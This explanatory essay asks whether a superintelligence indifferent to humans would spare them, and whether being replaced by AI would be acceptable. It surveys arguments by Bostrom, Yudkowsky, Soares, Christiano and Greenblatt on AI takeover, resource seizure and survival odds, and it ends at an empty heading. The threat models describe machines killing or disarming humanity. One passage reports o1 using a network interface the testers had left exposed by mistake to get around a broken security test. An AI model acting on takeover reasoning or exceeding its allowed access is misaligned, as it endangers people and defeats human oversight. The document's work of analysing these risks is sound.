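# Would superintelligent machines have a reason to spare human beings, and would it be acceptable if they replaced us?

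## The two questions and the terms they need

A superintelligence is an artificial mind that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including planning and invention. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) excludes the chess computer Deep Blue because it excels in only one narrow domain. He also excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do what no single person can but are too loosely integrated to count as one intellect.

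The debate about what superintelligent machines would mean for humanity centers on two questions. The first is whether machines far more capable than people, and not built to care about them, would have any reason to leave humans alive and in possession of resources. Answering it requires a prediction. The second is whether it would be acceptable for such machines to replace humanity, which is a value judgment.

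People can easily answer one of these questions and believe they have answered both. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) sets out an influential argument by Joe Carlsmith whose last two premises separate the two. The first of these premises is that AI systems that seek power will end up disempowering humanity completely, and the second is that this would be an existential catastrophe. Thorstad notes that a person can accept the prediction but deny that it would be a catastrophe, for instance because the minds that came after us might be wiser and more numerous than we are.

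A verdict on whether our replacement would be acceptable also doesn't settle the forecast of what machines would do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue against building superintelligence any time soon. They write in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that wiping out humanity would be "a grotesque tragedy in its own right". Even if they are right, we still do not know how a machine would behave if its only goal were to calculate the decimals of pi, because the tragedy would not affect its choices. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that such a machine might cooperate with people for as long as cooperation produced more decimals, and would turn on them as soon as it expected to get more from destroying them.

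### Goals and reasons

A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake. An agent has an *instrumental reason* to do something when doing it serves a goal the agent already has. Someone who wants to see a friend in another city has an instrumental reason to buy a train ticket, but no longer has that reason if the friend moves next door.

A *normative reason* is a consideration that counts in favour of an act, whether or not it motivates the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason to introduce it, even if the minister is corrupt and does so only because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company.

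So the question whether a superintelligence would "have a reason" to spare us is ambiguous. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can have a normative reason that serves none of their desires. On a simple desire-based account, a machine that wants nothing to which human survival contributes has no reason of any kind to preserve us. On an account that ties reasons to what is valuable, it may have an excellent reason and ignore it. For the people concerned the result is the same. The predictive question is therefore about the considerations that would actually move the machine, and most attempts to answer it look for instrumental ones. (Some philosophers think a sufficiently intelligent mind would come to recognise normative reasons and act on them, which would change the picture.)

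### The paperclip maximiser

The stock example of a dangerous machine without malice is the superintelligence in Bostrom's 2003 essay whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It resists any attempt to alter that goal, and it turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. This happens because well-meaning programmers made a mistake in designing its goal system. *Paperclip maximizer* (2022) explains that the example uses paperclips because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because paperclips stir none of the feelings that curing cancer or winning wars would.

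The example rests on two claims. The first, the *orthogonality thesis*, is that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. Bostrom, who gave the thesis its name and standard wording in 2012, uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. This definition leaves open whether a mind with that skill must also be good, or rational in some richer sense. He allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold very complex goals, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, not which goals are likely or how hard it would be to give a machine the goals we want. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) is among the works that reject such a clean separation of intelligence from values.

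*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and survival. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, guard their goals against modification, protect themselves and acquire resources, unless their designers explicitly counteracted these tendencies. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, used chess to explain self-protection: a machine that wants to play good chess can't do so if it is turned off, so it should try to prevent that. Bostrom credits Omohundro with the pioneering work but objects to the word "drive", noting that people have no drive to fill out their tax returns even though doing so serves many of their goals.

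The item on the list that matters most for humans is resources. Even a machine with a modest goal may seek large amounts of them. A machine that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using matter and energy to check the count, as long as it had no better use for either. Bostrom observes in a footnote that people might be threats to such a machine, and that "they certainly constitute physical resources".

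People disagree about how much all this lets anyone predict. Thorstad distinguishes the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that intelligent agents will pursue it, and from the far stronger claim that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter to Thorstad too. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that every capable AI system will be ruthless. It applies much less to a machine that has no regard for people, since Thorstad's scruples are what rule out the robbery. The objection is therefore mainly relevant to whether we are likely to build such a machine.

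Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses a formal model to test the claim that power is a convergent goal. Tarsney represents complete ignorance of an agent's final goals by drawing its preferences over outcomes at random, with no outcome favoured in advance, and assumes that the agent chooses whatever gives it the highest expected satisfaction of those preferences. A goal counts as convergent if such an agent is more likely than not to pursue it. Tarsney concludes that the claim has some truth but may be of limited use for prediction, because in many situations nobody can tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without first knowing its goals. The prediction is firmer for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, and a superintelligence without rivals would be in roughly that position.

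### Three meanings of "value-neutral"

"Value-neutral" can describe three things that have little in common: a machine with no goals, a machine with goals that leave humans out, or an ethics in which it does not matter what a mind is made of.

A machine with no goals is neutral in the way a pocket calculator is, and it is not an agent. Tarsney roughly defines an artificial agent as a system that has goals in the external world and beliefs about that world, and does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals. A calculator has no reason to spare or harm anyone, so the predictive question does not arise for it. But a machine without goals may not stay that way. Tarsney points out that a language model, which is not particularly agentic on its own, can become part of an agent when a user supplies an objective, the model draws up a plan, and a larger program carries it out.

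An *indifferent machine* has goals, perhaps enormously ambitious ones, but they give no weight, for or against, to what happens to humans. The paperclip maximiser is an example. A machine with *slight care* places a very small but real weight on the wishes of existing humans. Some writers call this "pseudokindness".

An ethics that is neutral about what minds are made of is a standard for judging outcomes that treats transistors and neurons alike. It depends on *moral status*, which a being has if its interests count morally for its own sake. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* discusses how we might assess whether an AI system has moral status. People who judge outcomes this way usually object to *speciesism*, which means giving a being's interests more or less weight merely because of its species.

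Confusing the indifferent machine with the neutral ethics leads to bad arguments. One such argument is that we should not mind if a superintelligence replaces us, because it is a mind that runs on computer chips and preferring brains to chips is mere prejudice. Neither premise covers what the machine would do with the world afterwards, or whether anyone would be there to enjoy it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept the neutral ethics, and write that they care about the welfare of minds with no human-like body and with values nothing like ours. They still oppose the machine because they think it might not be conscious and, even if it were, would probably not want to fill the universe with flourishing minds. *Unpicking Extinction* quotes Bostrom's picture of a similar outcome, an "uninhabited society" that is technologically advanced and builds complex structures but contains no conscious being. One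 can doubt that things would go this way, but fearing it does not imply prejudice against silicon.

The confusion can also make people too hopeful. People who hear that a machine is neutral may picture a fair judge, who gives both parties' interests equal weight, but an indifferent machine gives those interests no weight at all. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore see no contradiction in welcoming very alien minds while refusing to give absolute power to a mind that would leave no room for others.

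### Replacement, handover and transformation

*Succession* means that artificial minds take humanity's place as the dominant agent on Earth. *Successionism* is the view that this is acceptable or desirable if the successors are good enough. But several different futures are called succession, and a person may welcome one of them and be appalled by another.

*Replacement* is succession in which human beings cease to exist. In a *handover*, humans survive, but AI takes over the direction of society with their consent or acquiescence. People would then give up control, which *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A population could be well fed and safe but lack that ability in any matter of importance. Chin and colleagues note that control comes at different levels, so people might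 lose it over the course of their civilisation but keep it over their own households. They also describe work by the philosopher Adam Bales that distinguishes domination, in which AI systems actively exercise power over humans, from disenfranchisement, in which the systems play the key role in determining humanity's future. A handover resembles disenfranchisement. It could also happen through the gradual loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state that Kulveit and colleagues describe in work Chin and colleagues also discuss.

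*Transformation* is the case in which humans turn into something else, either by radically enhancing their bodies and brains or by uploading, which means scanning a brain and running the same structures on a computer so that memory and personality survive. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) stresses that this differs from replacement by newly built AI, which would displace us "like an invasive species let loose on an island". Torres opposes both, and complains that journalists who write only about replacement overlook how many people in Silicon Valley hope for transformation.

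Torres also doubts that transformed and untransformed humans could live side by side for long. Torres's reasoning is that ordinary people would be useless to their posthuman rulers and would use up resources, so the rulers would have no apparent reason to keep them. This raises the predictive question about our descendants instead of our machines. The argument also assumes that these descendants would care as little for ordinary humans as an indifferent machine would, but minds that began as human might well care more.

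Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, points out that "human extinction" has several meanings, which can lead to conflicting conclusions about which future would be best. For example, if everyone alive chose to upload their minds to computers, the biological species would end, but whether humanity had gone extinct would depend on how we define "humanity".

### Aligned to whom?

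*Alignment* means making an AI system's goals and conduct fit what its makers, its users or humanity intend or value. It comes in degrees. In Thorstad's example, a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. The predictive question concerns extreme cases, in which alignment has failed or nobody attempted it, and the system gives human survival no weight.

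Tarsney describes the alignment problem as making sure artificial agents want what we want them to want, but "we" could mean humanity or the developers. By one definition Thorstad collects, goals are misaligned if they are undesirable from a human perspective, while another definition compares a model's goals with the ones its developers intended. These definitions agree only if the developers want what is good for everyone. A superintelligence that faithfully served one company's owners, as its developers intended, would be aligned by the second definition, but it could still treat everyone else as an indifferent machine would. Any reason it had to spare them would depend on what its owners wanted.

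In 2003, Bostrom warned that the creators of a superintelligence might build it to serve only themselves or whoever commissioned it, and he listed this danger alongside the paperclip accident. He thought that at least all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures, should get a significant share of its benefits. He was less concerned about the exact division because he reasoned that, if the benefits were vast enough, even a tiny share would guarantee a person a very long and very good life.

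## Earth's sunlight and a billionaire's $77: what an indifferent machine would leave us

Bostrom's point about tiny shares assumed that someone had built the machine to share. Other people use similar arithmetic to argue that we would be safe even from an indifferent machine. Earth is a tiny part of the solar system, so a superintelligence could take nearly everything and still leave us our planet. Effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster, often argue this way. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss this argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the question "It's a big universe. Why wouldn't AI just leave us alone?"

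### The price of a hole in the shell

Yudkowsky (2024) replies with a calculation in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. Suppose a superintelligence surrounds the Sun with a Dyson shell, a layer of collectors that captures all of its light. The shell would give off waste heat as infrared, and Earth would receive only this infrared unless the machine left a hole for sunlight.

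By the time sunlight reaches Earth's orbit, it has spread over a sphere of area 4πd², where d is the distance from the Sun. Earth blocks a disc of area πR², where R is Earth's radius. Earth's share is therefore

πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d²

With R at about 6.4 million metres and d at about 150 billion metres, this comes to roughly 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky takes the same share of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, and gets $77.18. Arnault could easily afford to send you $77, but that doesn't mean he will.

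(The figure is a minimum. The Sun is much wider than Earth, so a shell halfway between them would need a hole about 700,000 kilometres across to keep our daylight at full strength, and around five millionths of the Sun's output would escape through it. On Arnault's scale that is closer to $900,000, unless the machine also caught the light that missed us.)

Yudkowsky concludes only that the size of a fortune gives its owner no reason to spend any of it on a goal the owner doesn't have. This is compatible with Arnault doing some good with his money. Even if Arnault threw his money away at random, $77 at a time, he would run out after about 2.2 billion purchases. There are far more possible purchases than that, so any particular one would probably never happen.

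One reader objected that keeping the sunlight we already have is different from receiving a gift. In this reader's version, you founded a company that made $77 a year, and Arnault seized it and built it into a giant. You ask him to keep paying you the $77 so that you don't starve. The real Arnault might well agree, but we expect him to because he is a person who can feel sympathy or shame. An indifferent machine, by definition, gives our prior claim no weight. The objection works only if we assume the machine will have some human feeling, which is a separate dispute.

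### Why not an easygoing machine?

The calculation also assumes that some machine will try to capture all the sunlight. A machine whose goals required only a few gigawatts would have no use for a Dyson shell. Yudkowsky's simplest reply is that AI companies would not settle for such a machine. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped, Meta or some other company would continue building, because an AI with such modest goals is not the most profitable kind.

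Yudkowsky also argues that training an AI to solve hard problems makes it tenacious. His example is o1, a model that OpenAI trained by rewarding chains of reasoning that ended in correct answers. In training, o1 learned to notice mistakes, back up and try another route. During a security test, it had to break into a program on another machine and retrieve a hidden string of text, but a bug in the test had stopped the program from starting. The model scanned the network, found a control interface that the testers had left exposed by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the program with a command that printed the string. Yudkowsky compares o1 to the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn without anything like human passion. A version that let you have a pawn whenever it was certain to win could be built, but it would be more complicated.

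The o1 episode is good evidence that this sort of training produces persistence on an assigned task. It is weaker evidence about whether a machine would seek unlimited resources, since printing one string was enough to finish the job. For that, Yudkowsky relies on two more technical arguments. The first is that a machine built to get merely good enough results has no reason to avoid building a helper that does as well as possible, because the helper's results will also be good enough. The second is that if training gives a machine a hundred different goals, it will always have a use for a little more energy if even one of them has no limit.

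These arguments don't show that every machine would end up this way, but it may be enough if some do. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), written by Ryan Greenblatt for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers machines that dislike rapid growth. If several machines share power and only some want a fast industrial expansion, Greenblatt expects it to go ahead unless the machines coordinate or the others actively fight it.

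### Energy and rivals

Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, gives further reasons for an indifferent machine to kill us, one of which is that living things contain energy. He recalls, while warning that he hasn't checked the figure for years, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting the sunlight that falls on it in a day. A machine that wanted to spread through space could use this energy to start sooner, and so reach some galaxies before the expansion of the universe carried them out of range. The Sun and the asteroids hold far more energy, but the machine can take that too, so it has reason to burn the biosphere as long as this yields more energy than harvesting it uses.

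Still, this is very little energy for a machine that has a star's entire output. If Soares's figure is right, the biosphere holds about as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun in ten days. The Sun gives off that much in less than half a millisecond. The biosphere would mainly tempt a machine that hadn't built its shell yet.

Soares's other reason is that people who have built one superintelligence could build a second, which could threaten the first even if humans alone might not. Soares thinks taking us apart would be easier than monitoring us well enough to prevent this, especially as we would try to evade the monitoring.

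Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on Soares's post, disagreed. He argued that the machines could assign several superintelligent police to every human being, and that this would take little energy compared with keeping the humans alive. If he is right, a powerful machine that feared a rival would have a reason to disarm and supervise us. That fear alone would be a reason to kill us only if the machine was too weak to disarm and supervise us, or gave our lives no weight at all.

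Soares accepts that a machine would let us live if it liked having us around. People still keep horses, long after cars replaced them, because some people like horses. But he thinks making a machine care about us even a tiny bit, and keep caring as it grows more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, replied at length under the post. He thinks that an AI takeover has about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. But he thought Soares had explained poorly why the chance was nearer 50% than 1%, because Soares hadn't asked how much a machine would gain by killing us. Christiano guessed that it would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources.

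Most of that gain comes from speed. A machine that built up its industry as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat and kill a lot of people incidentally. Christiano finds this more plausible than people dying because of a Dyson shell, and much more important. Keeping Earth livable would slow the machine down, probably by something closer to a month than a year, and a month's delay would lose it very little of what it could eventually reach. He calls the energy in the biosphere a rounding error by comparison, and thinks the same of the threat from human resistance if the machine is very powerful. Even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of serious trouble from us much lower than one in a billion.

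If the stakes are this small for the machine, even a very weak preference about humans, for or against, would outweigh them. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year for the entire species. People would happily spend much more than that on all sorts of things, including preserving the environment, helping aliens, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects the preferences of AI systems to be messy too, and he sees many ways for a machine to end up caring slightly about the civilisation that created it. He could imagine someone talking him down to a 50% chance that a machine would care at all, but not to 10%. (He also thinks that acausal trade might give a machine a reason to be kind.)

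His 50% chance of mass death comes mostly from situations in which slight care would not be enough:

- **War between AI systems.** Christiano considered this the most likely cause. A society of machines would lose almost nothing in the long run by going a few days slower, but one side in a war could lose everything. A system that would gladly spend a trillionth of its resources to save us might still strip the Earth to beat an enemy.
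- **Takeover by weaker systems.** They might threaten people and carry out the threats, or they might have no reliable way to stop humans from fighting back except by killing them.
- **Other preferences.** A machine might want to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre, be too impatient to accept any delay, or simply not like humans very much.

Christiano thinks each of these is more likely than Soares's scenario, in which a machine doesn't care at all and kills us for the resources.

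Soares replied that he didn't expect long wars over resources, because he thought a single AI could probably gain a decisive advantage quickly. He also said that his post was only about utterly indifferent machines, and he added a note to make this clearer. Shulman still objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who ends up with the distant galaxies. He argued that if it isn't true that we will almost certainly die, saying so is misleading, just as it would be for climate activists to claim that missing the next emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares denied that he was misleading anybody. He could see no plausible future after such a takeover that didn't involve something he would call death, although he allowed for exotic possibilities such as aliens restoring us from stored copies.

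By this point, little disagreement remained about the strictly indifferent machine. Greenblatt is much more hopeful than Soares, but in the Redwood Research notes he too expects that if machines had effectively all the power and no motive of any kind to keep humans alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. They disagree about how much a machine would have to care to spare humans, and whether it would care that much.

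### What it would cost to keep us

Yudkowsky points out that if a machine did care about us, the solar system wouldn't need to be large for it to keep us alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts. That is less than five millionths of the roughly 174,000 terawatts of sunlight that reach Earth. We would need more than that to grow food, because crops turn only around 1% of sunlight into food energy at best, but even a hundred times as much would be less than 0.05% of Earth's sunlight.

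How small the cost looks depends on what we compare it with. The last column applies each share to Arnault's fortune.

| What the machine gives up | Compared with | Share | Out of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 gigawatts for human bodies | Sunlight reaching Earth | 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ | $780,000 |
| All the sunlight reaching Earth | The Sun's output | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | $77 |
| 800 gigawatts for human bodies | The Sun's output | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.04 cents |
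| All the sunlight reaching Earth | 100 billion stars like the Sun | 4.5 × 10⁻²¹ | Under a millionth of a cent |
| Up to a year's delay (Greenblatt's estimate) | Everything the machine could ever reach | Under 10⁻⁹ | Under $170 |

Earth's sunlight hardly matters to a machine that can travel to other stars, so the main drawback of sparing us is delay. Greenblatt thinks that keeping humans physically alive would probably slow the machine's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The machine could build at full speed until it had enough industry to make shelters, pause while it moved everyone in, and then continue. Letting people keep a habitable Earth would delay it longer, perhaps by up to three years, but he still estimates the loss at around a billionth of the total or less. After the initial delay, giving humans an entire star would use less than 10⁻²⁰ of the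 machine's resources.

A machine that kept us alive might still destroy the Earth's environment. Greenblatt notes that one with an extremely small motive to keep us alive could still boil the oceans and leave us in a shelter. It might also keep us only as uploads, which he thought could take as little as a trillionth of its resources.

Even a billionth of a machine's resources can be a lot. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, one reader supposed that preserving Earth now would leave the machine with one fewer galaxy later. Even if that was only a billionth of all the galaxies it could reach, it would be a hundred billion stars. The reader argued that caring slightly about something doesn't mean spending a small share of your resources on it. If you value peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents, you buy only peaches rather than spending 1% of your fruit budget on apples.

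Greenblatt answered that he meant a different kind of caring, in which a machine would set aside a billionth of its resources for us however rich it turned out to be. He agreed that a machine that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would not spare us. But people aren't usually like that, he said, and even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The reader thought this was a reasonable description of humans but a bad fit for a typical AI trained by reinforcement learning.

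Some invented numbers from another reader's comment show how much depends on this. Suppose that a machine loses one unit of value by killing a human, and that a star it can use is worth a thousand units. Sparing 8 billion people is then worth 8 million stars to it. The reader offers this as an example of a machine that would slow down for us. But if the machine loses a galaxy of a hundred billion stars by waiting a year, sparing us is worth a delay of only about 42 minutes. A machine that reserves a billionth of its resources for us could wait the whole year if that galaxy was a billionth of what it could reach.

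A larger reachable universe also helps us only if the machine gives us a fixed share of its resources. If it puts a fixed value on each life, having more galaxies within reach means it loses more with each day of delay, so it is less likely to spare us. People who take comfort in the size of the universe are therefore assuming that the machine will care about us in proportion to its wealth.

### Would it care about us, or about something like us?

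Christiano and Soares argued about slight care in more detail in a second exchange. Christiano defined it roughly as the share of its resources an agent would spend helping whatever weak agents happen to exist to get what they want. Soares called it "pseudokindness."

Christiano's main evidence was that humans have this small amount of kindness. He thinks we would collectively spend much more than a millionth of our resources on protecting the preferences of weaker creatures. To fall below a trillionth, an AI would have to be a million times less kind than we are. He saw no strong reason to expect this, since such slight kindness takes so few resources that competition would barely select against it. One might object that humans are a single example and that this kindness may be a human quirk. Christiano replied that it would be a mistake to assume AI will like art because we do, but that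 any species about to build a powerful AI would ask whether it will be kind, so we didn't choose the question because of what humans happen to be like.

#### Does training on human data help?

AI systems also learn by imitating people, and being kind to people works well for them during training. Christiano thought this gave them at least as good a chance of ending up slightly kind as evolution gave us.

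Yudkowsky thinks training of this kind produces a taste for substitutes, much as evolution selected our ancestors for eating well and having children and ended up with people who like ice cream and use condoms. Christiano found this unconvincing, because by the same reasoning humans should have lost their kindness once their circumstances changed, and they mostly haven't. He was more impressed by the argument that evolution shaped our motives while we were still fairly stupid, whereas companies keep training their models as the models get smarter, which could remove any kindness the models started with. But he thought this would happen only if kindness was a disadvantage in training.

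Another commenter pointed out that humanity produced Stalin as well as the Buddha, so a machine that inherits a little human motivation could inherit almost anything. Training on human data seems to make an AI more likely to start out with some regard for people. It is much weaker evidence about what the AI will care about after it has thought hard about its own goals and gained the power to rearrange the world.

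#### An improved version of humanity

Soares's deeper worry was that the machine would care about something close to us and would prefer an improved version. He doubted that even humans are pseudokind in Christiano's sense. He might satisfy every fish's preferences for $5, but not if the same $5 could turn the fish into wiser creatures that understood friendship. In the discussion under his post, he added that people who decided to preserve the environment might also change it deeply, for example by ending the suffering of wild animals. If a machine treated us the same way, the result would be a facsimile of humanity.

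Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where they were arguing, thought that the idea of kindness to existing creatures might not survive serious reflection. People once wondered how to treat the gods fairly. Most people who stopped believing in those gods stopped finding the idea useful, without becoming any crueller. An AI might likewise stop finding the idea of "what humans want" useful.

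Christiano replied that ordinary people don't behave like this. If we were trying to help some creatures and found that they hated what we were doing, we would try something else. We don't need a perfect theory of what someone wants to know that they don't want to be murdered. Another participant added that anyone unsure how to help an alien species can always leave it alone.

This reply is strong if the machine cares about what actual people want, because people can tell it, but it doesn't help if the machine values humans the way a breeder values dogs, without asking what they want. Christiano and Soares never settled which kind of care training is more likely to produce, and they had no superintelligences to examine.

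#### Granting wishes

Even a machine that tried to give people exactly what they asked for could be dangerous. Soares imagined one that spent a trillionth of its resources on granting wishes, and he suspected that only the most careful and conscientious people would still be alive and well after using theirs. It isn't clear what such a machine should do for a baby, who might or might not want to grow up. He thought people would typically agree to one change after another and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. Many teenagers have foolish philosophies, and some might commit to one permanently if they had the power.

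Christiano thought that respecting someone's preferences normally includes respecting their autonomy, which would rule out much of this. The argument made Soares slightly more inclined to think that a misaligned superintelligence might keep existing people around and warp them in some direction it preferred, instead of killing them.

One commenter asked why a machine that might have a trillionth of its preferences devoted to protecting weak creatures couldn't have another trillionth devoted to enjoying their suffering. Christiano had explicitly set spite aside to concentrate on indifference, but his argument that small preferences matter when the stakes are low applies to bad preferences as well.

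### Estimates of survival

Greenblatt's notes contain the most detailed attempt to combine these considerations. He estimates that if misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power, about half of the people alive would die in expectation, with about a 25% chance of human extinction. These figures include some fates other than ordinary death, such as having one's brain rewired without consent to approve of the AI. He describes the notes as low-effort and very speculative.

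He starts with an 85% chance that the machines have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, either because they care or because someone else would reward them for it. He gives a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough, because the machines are impatient, are racing each other, or never get around to such a minor priority. This leaves roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. After adjusting for machines that care a lot and machines that don't want to expand quickly, he puts the chance of extinction from industrial expansion at 15%. He adds 4% for machines that want to kill us or do something equally bad to us, and about 5% for deaths during the takeover itself. He expects about 35% of people to die even if humanity isn't wiped out.

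The result depends heavily on the first number. One reader of Redwood Research's version of the notes put the chance that the machines would care even a little at 10–15% at most, with only about 1% coming from preferences formed in training and most of the rest from possible dealings with aliens. With 15% in place of 85%, Greenblatt's first step gives only a 12% chance that a small motive exists and is enough to save us.

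Greenblatt has changed his mind several times. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he first gave a 50% chance that AI would kill more than 99% of people after a takeover, and a two-thirds chance that, if so, it would kill everyone. He soon lowered the 50% to about a third, and in a later edit to 20%. He became more pessimistic again in the comments on his own notes. There he gave about a 35% chance that AI systems would intrinsically care about us enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on us. He also raised to about 35% the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity or do something similarly bad to them.

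Others objected to the middle of his range, where a large part of humanity dies and the rest survive. One commenter compared takeovers to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal accidents kill everyone on board, and few kill around half the passengers. The commenter argued that if the oceans began to boil, people would fight back desperately, which would give a machine that had been willing to ignore us a reason to exterminate us. The commenter expected about 89% of people to die if AI took over. This is a good argument against scenarios in which billions die by accident and the survivors don't fight back. It is weaker if the machine can disarm everyone first, as Shulman thinks a powerful one could.

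All these numbers are personal guesses, mostly from people who had spent years in the same debate, and there are no past takeovers to test them against. Christiano and Greenblatt both say the estimates shouldn't much change how seriously we take the risk, because a takeover would be a disaster even if most people survived.

The chance that an AI takeover would cause extinction affects how we read public warnings, which often leave it out. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, September 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. This is the overall chance of extinction, not the chance of extinction if a takeover happens. If all of that risk came from AI takeover and Hubinger shared Greenblatt's estimate that a quarter of takeovers would end in extinction,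 he would have to believe that a takeover within ten years was at least 40% likely. If he thought a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone, he would have to believe it was only a little over 10% likely.

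## Trade: whether humans would have anything worth buying

A machine that cared nothing for us would still have a reason to keep us alive if it could profit by trading with us. People who expect this usually rely on *comparative advantage*, David Ricardo's result that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. The economist Noah Smith (2024) used it in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* to argue that people might keep good jobs even if AI did every job better. Ricardo's result is correct, but it compares trading only with not trading, and a superintelligence might also be able to take what we have.

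### Hotdogs and buns

Yudkowsky gives an example with two imaginary countries. Freedonia is faster than Sylvania at making both hotdogs and buns, and each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns.

| | Time for 10 hotdogs | Time for 15 buns | Total work without trade | Total work with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours | 26 hours | 25 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours | 50 hours | 45 hours |

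Freedonia bakes 30 extra buns and trades them for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs. Baking the buns takes Freedonia 8 hours, but making the hotdogs would have taken it 9. Sylvania spends 15 hours making the extra hotdogs and saves the 20 hours it would have spent baking the buns. Both countries eat as much as before, but Freedonia has gained an hour and Sylvania five.

This works because of *opportunity cost*, which is what you give up by doing one thing instead of another. In the time each country takes to make one hotdog, Freedonia could bake 2.25 buns and Sylvania 1.5. Both countries therefore gain at any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hotdog, and here the price is 2. If Freedonia became a thousand times faster at making both foods, both countries would still gain at the same prices.

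The example assumes that the Sylvanians will still exist next year, that they will still have their fields, and that Freedonia can't easily rob them. Trade saves Freedonia one hour of work in 26. If its army could seize Sylvania without much trouble, Freedonia would compare that hour with everything Sylvania's fields could grow. Yudkowsky makes the same point about the European settlement of America. Settlers could gain by trading with Native Americans, but Native Americans' labour wasn't necessarily worth more to the settlers than the land.

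### What a machine gives up by leaving us our land

Suppose a plot of land receives a fixed amount of energy from the Sun each year. A family living there can use that energy to produce 1 unit of something a machine wants, while the machine could use it to produce 100. Even if the family paid its whole output in rent and ate nothing, the machine would be 99 units a year worse off than if it used the plot itself.

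More generally, let h be what people produce with the plot, s the part they must keep to stay alive, m what machines would produce with it, and c the yearly cost to the machine of taking the plot and holding it. People can pay at most h − s, and the machine gets m − c by taking the plot. It prefers the rent only if

h − s > m − c, which means c > m − h + s

With h = 1 and m = 100, taking the plot would have to cost more than 99 units a year. This holds whether the family has a comparative advantage in growing wheat or in mending shoes. To survive on the value of their work alone, people would have to do more with the energy than machines could, which Yudkowsky thinks would be rather odd. He compares the hope of buying sunlight to a plan to get $77 from Bernard Arnault by selling him an Oreo. Arnault might want one, and might even get $77 worth of pleasure from it, but he can buy one for less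 elsewhere.

But if the family owns the plot and the machine respects that ownership, the machine would pay up to 100 units a year to rent the plot. The family could then live far better than it ever did by working. A huge gap in productivity therefore greatly benefits people whose property is safe, even though it is terrible for people who have only their work to sell.

### Horses, furs and farmland

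Horses had only their work to offer. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s, but only about 3 million by 1960. Horses hadn't lost their comparative advantage, since they were still better at pulling things than at anything else. Smith explains that their food was getting cheaper, but stables took up land in cities and looking after horses took up people's time. Once motor vehicles arrived, people could use that land and time more profitably.

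Unlike horses, people can learn new trades, own property and negotiate, but these abilities didn't protect Native Americans' land. Native Americans sold furs to Europeans for more than two centuries, and both sides profited, but they still lost most of their land because settlers wanted to farm it. Congress took some of it through legislation. In 1887 it began dividing reservations into individual plots and opening the "surplus" to settlers, and by 1934 Native American landholdings had fallen from about 138 million acres to about 48 million.

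Unlike the settlers, a superintelligence could turn its trading partners into something else. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares suggests that it would take us apart once it could rearrange our atoms into a better trading partner, or into a drone that did the work without payment. He thinks people keep cows partly because we can't yet turn the same materials into something more useful. If laboratories learn to grow meat cheaply, there may soon be far fewer cows.

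### Work that machines might leave to us

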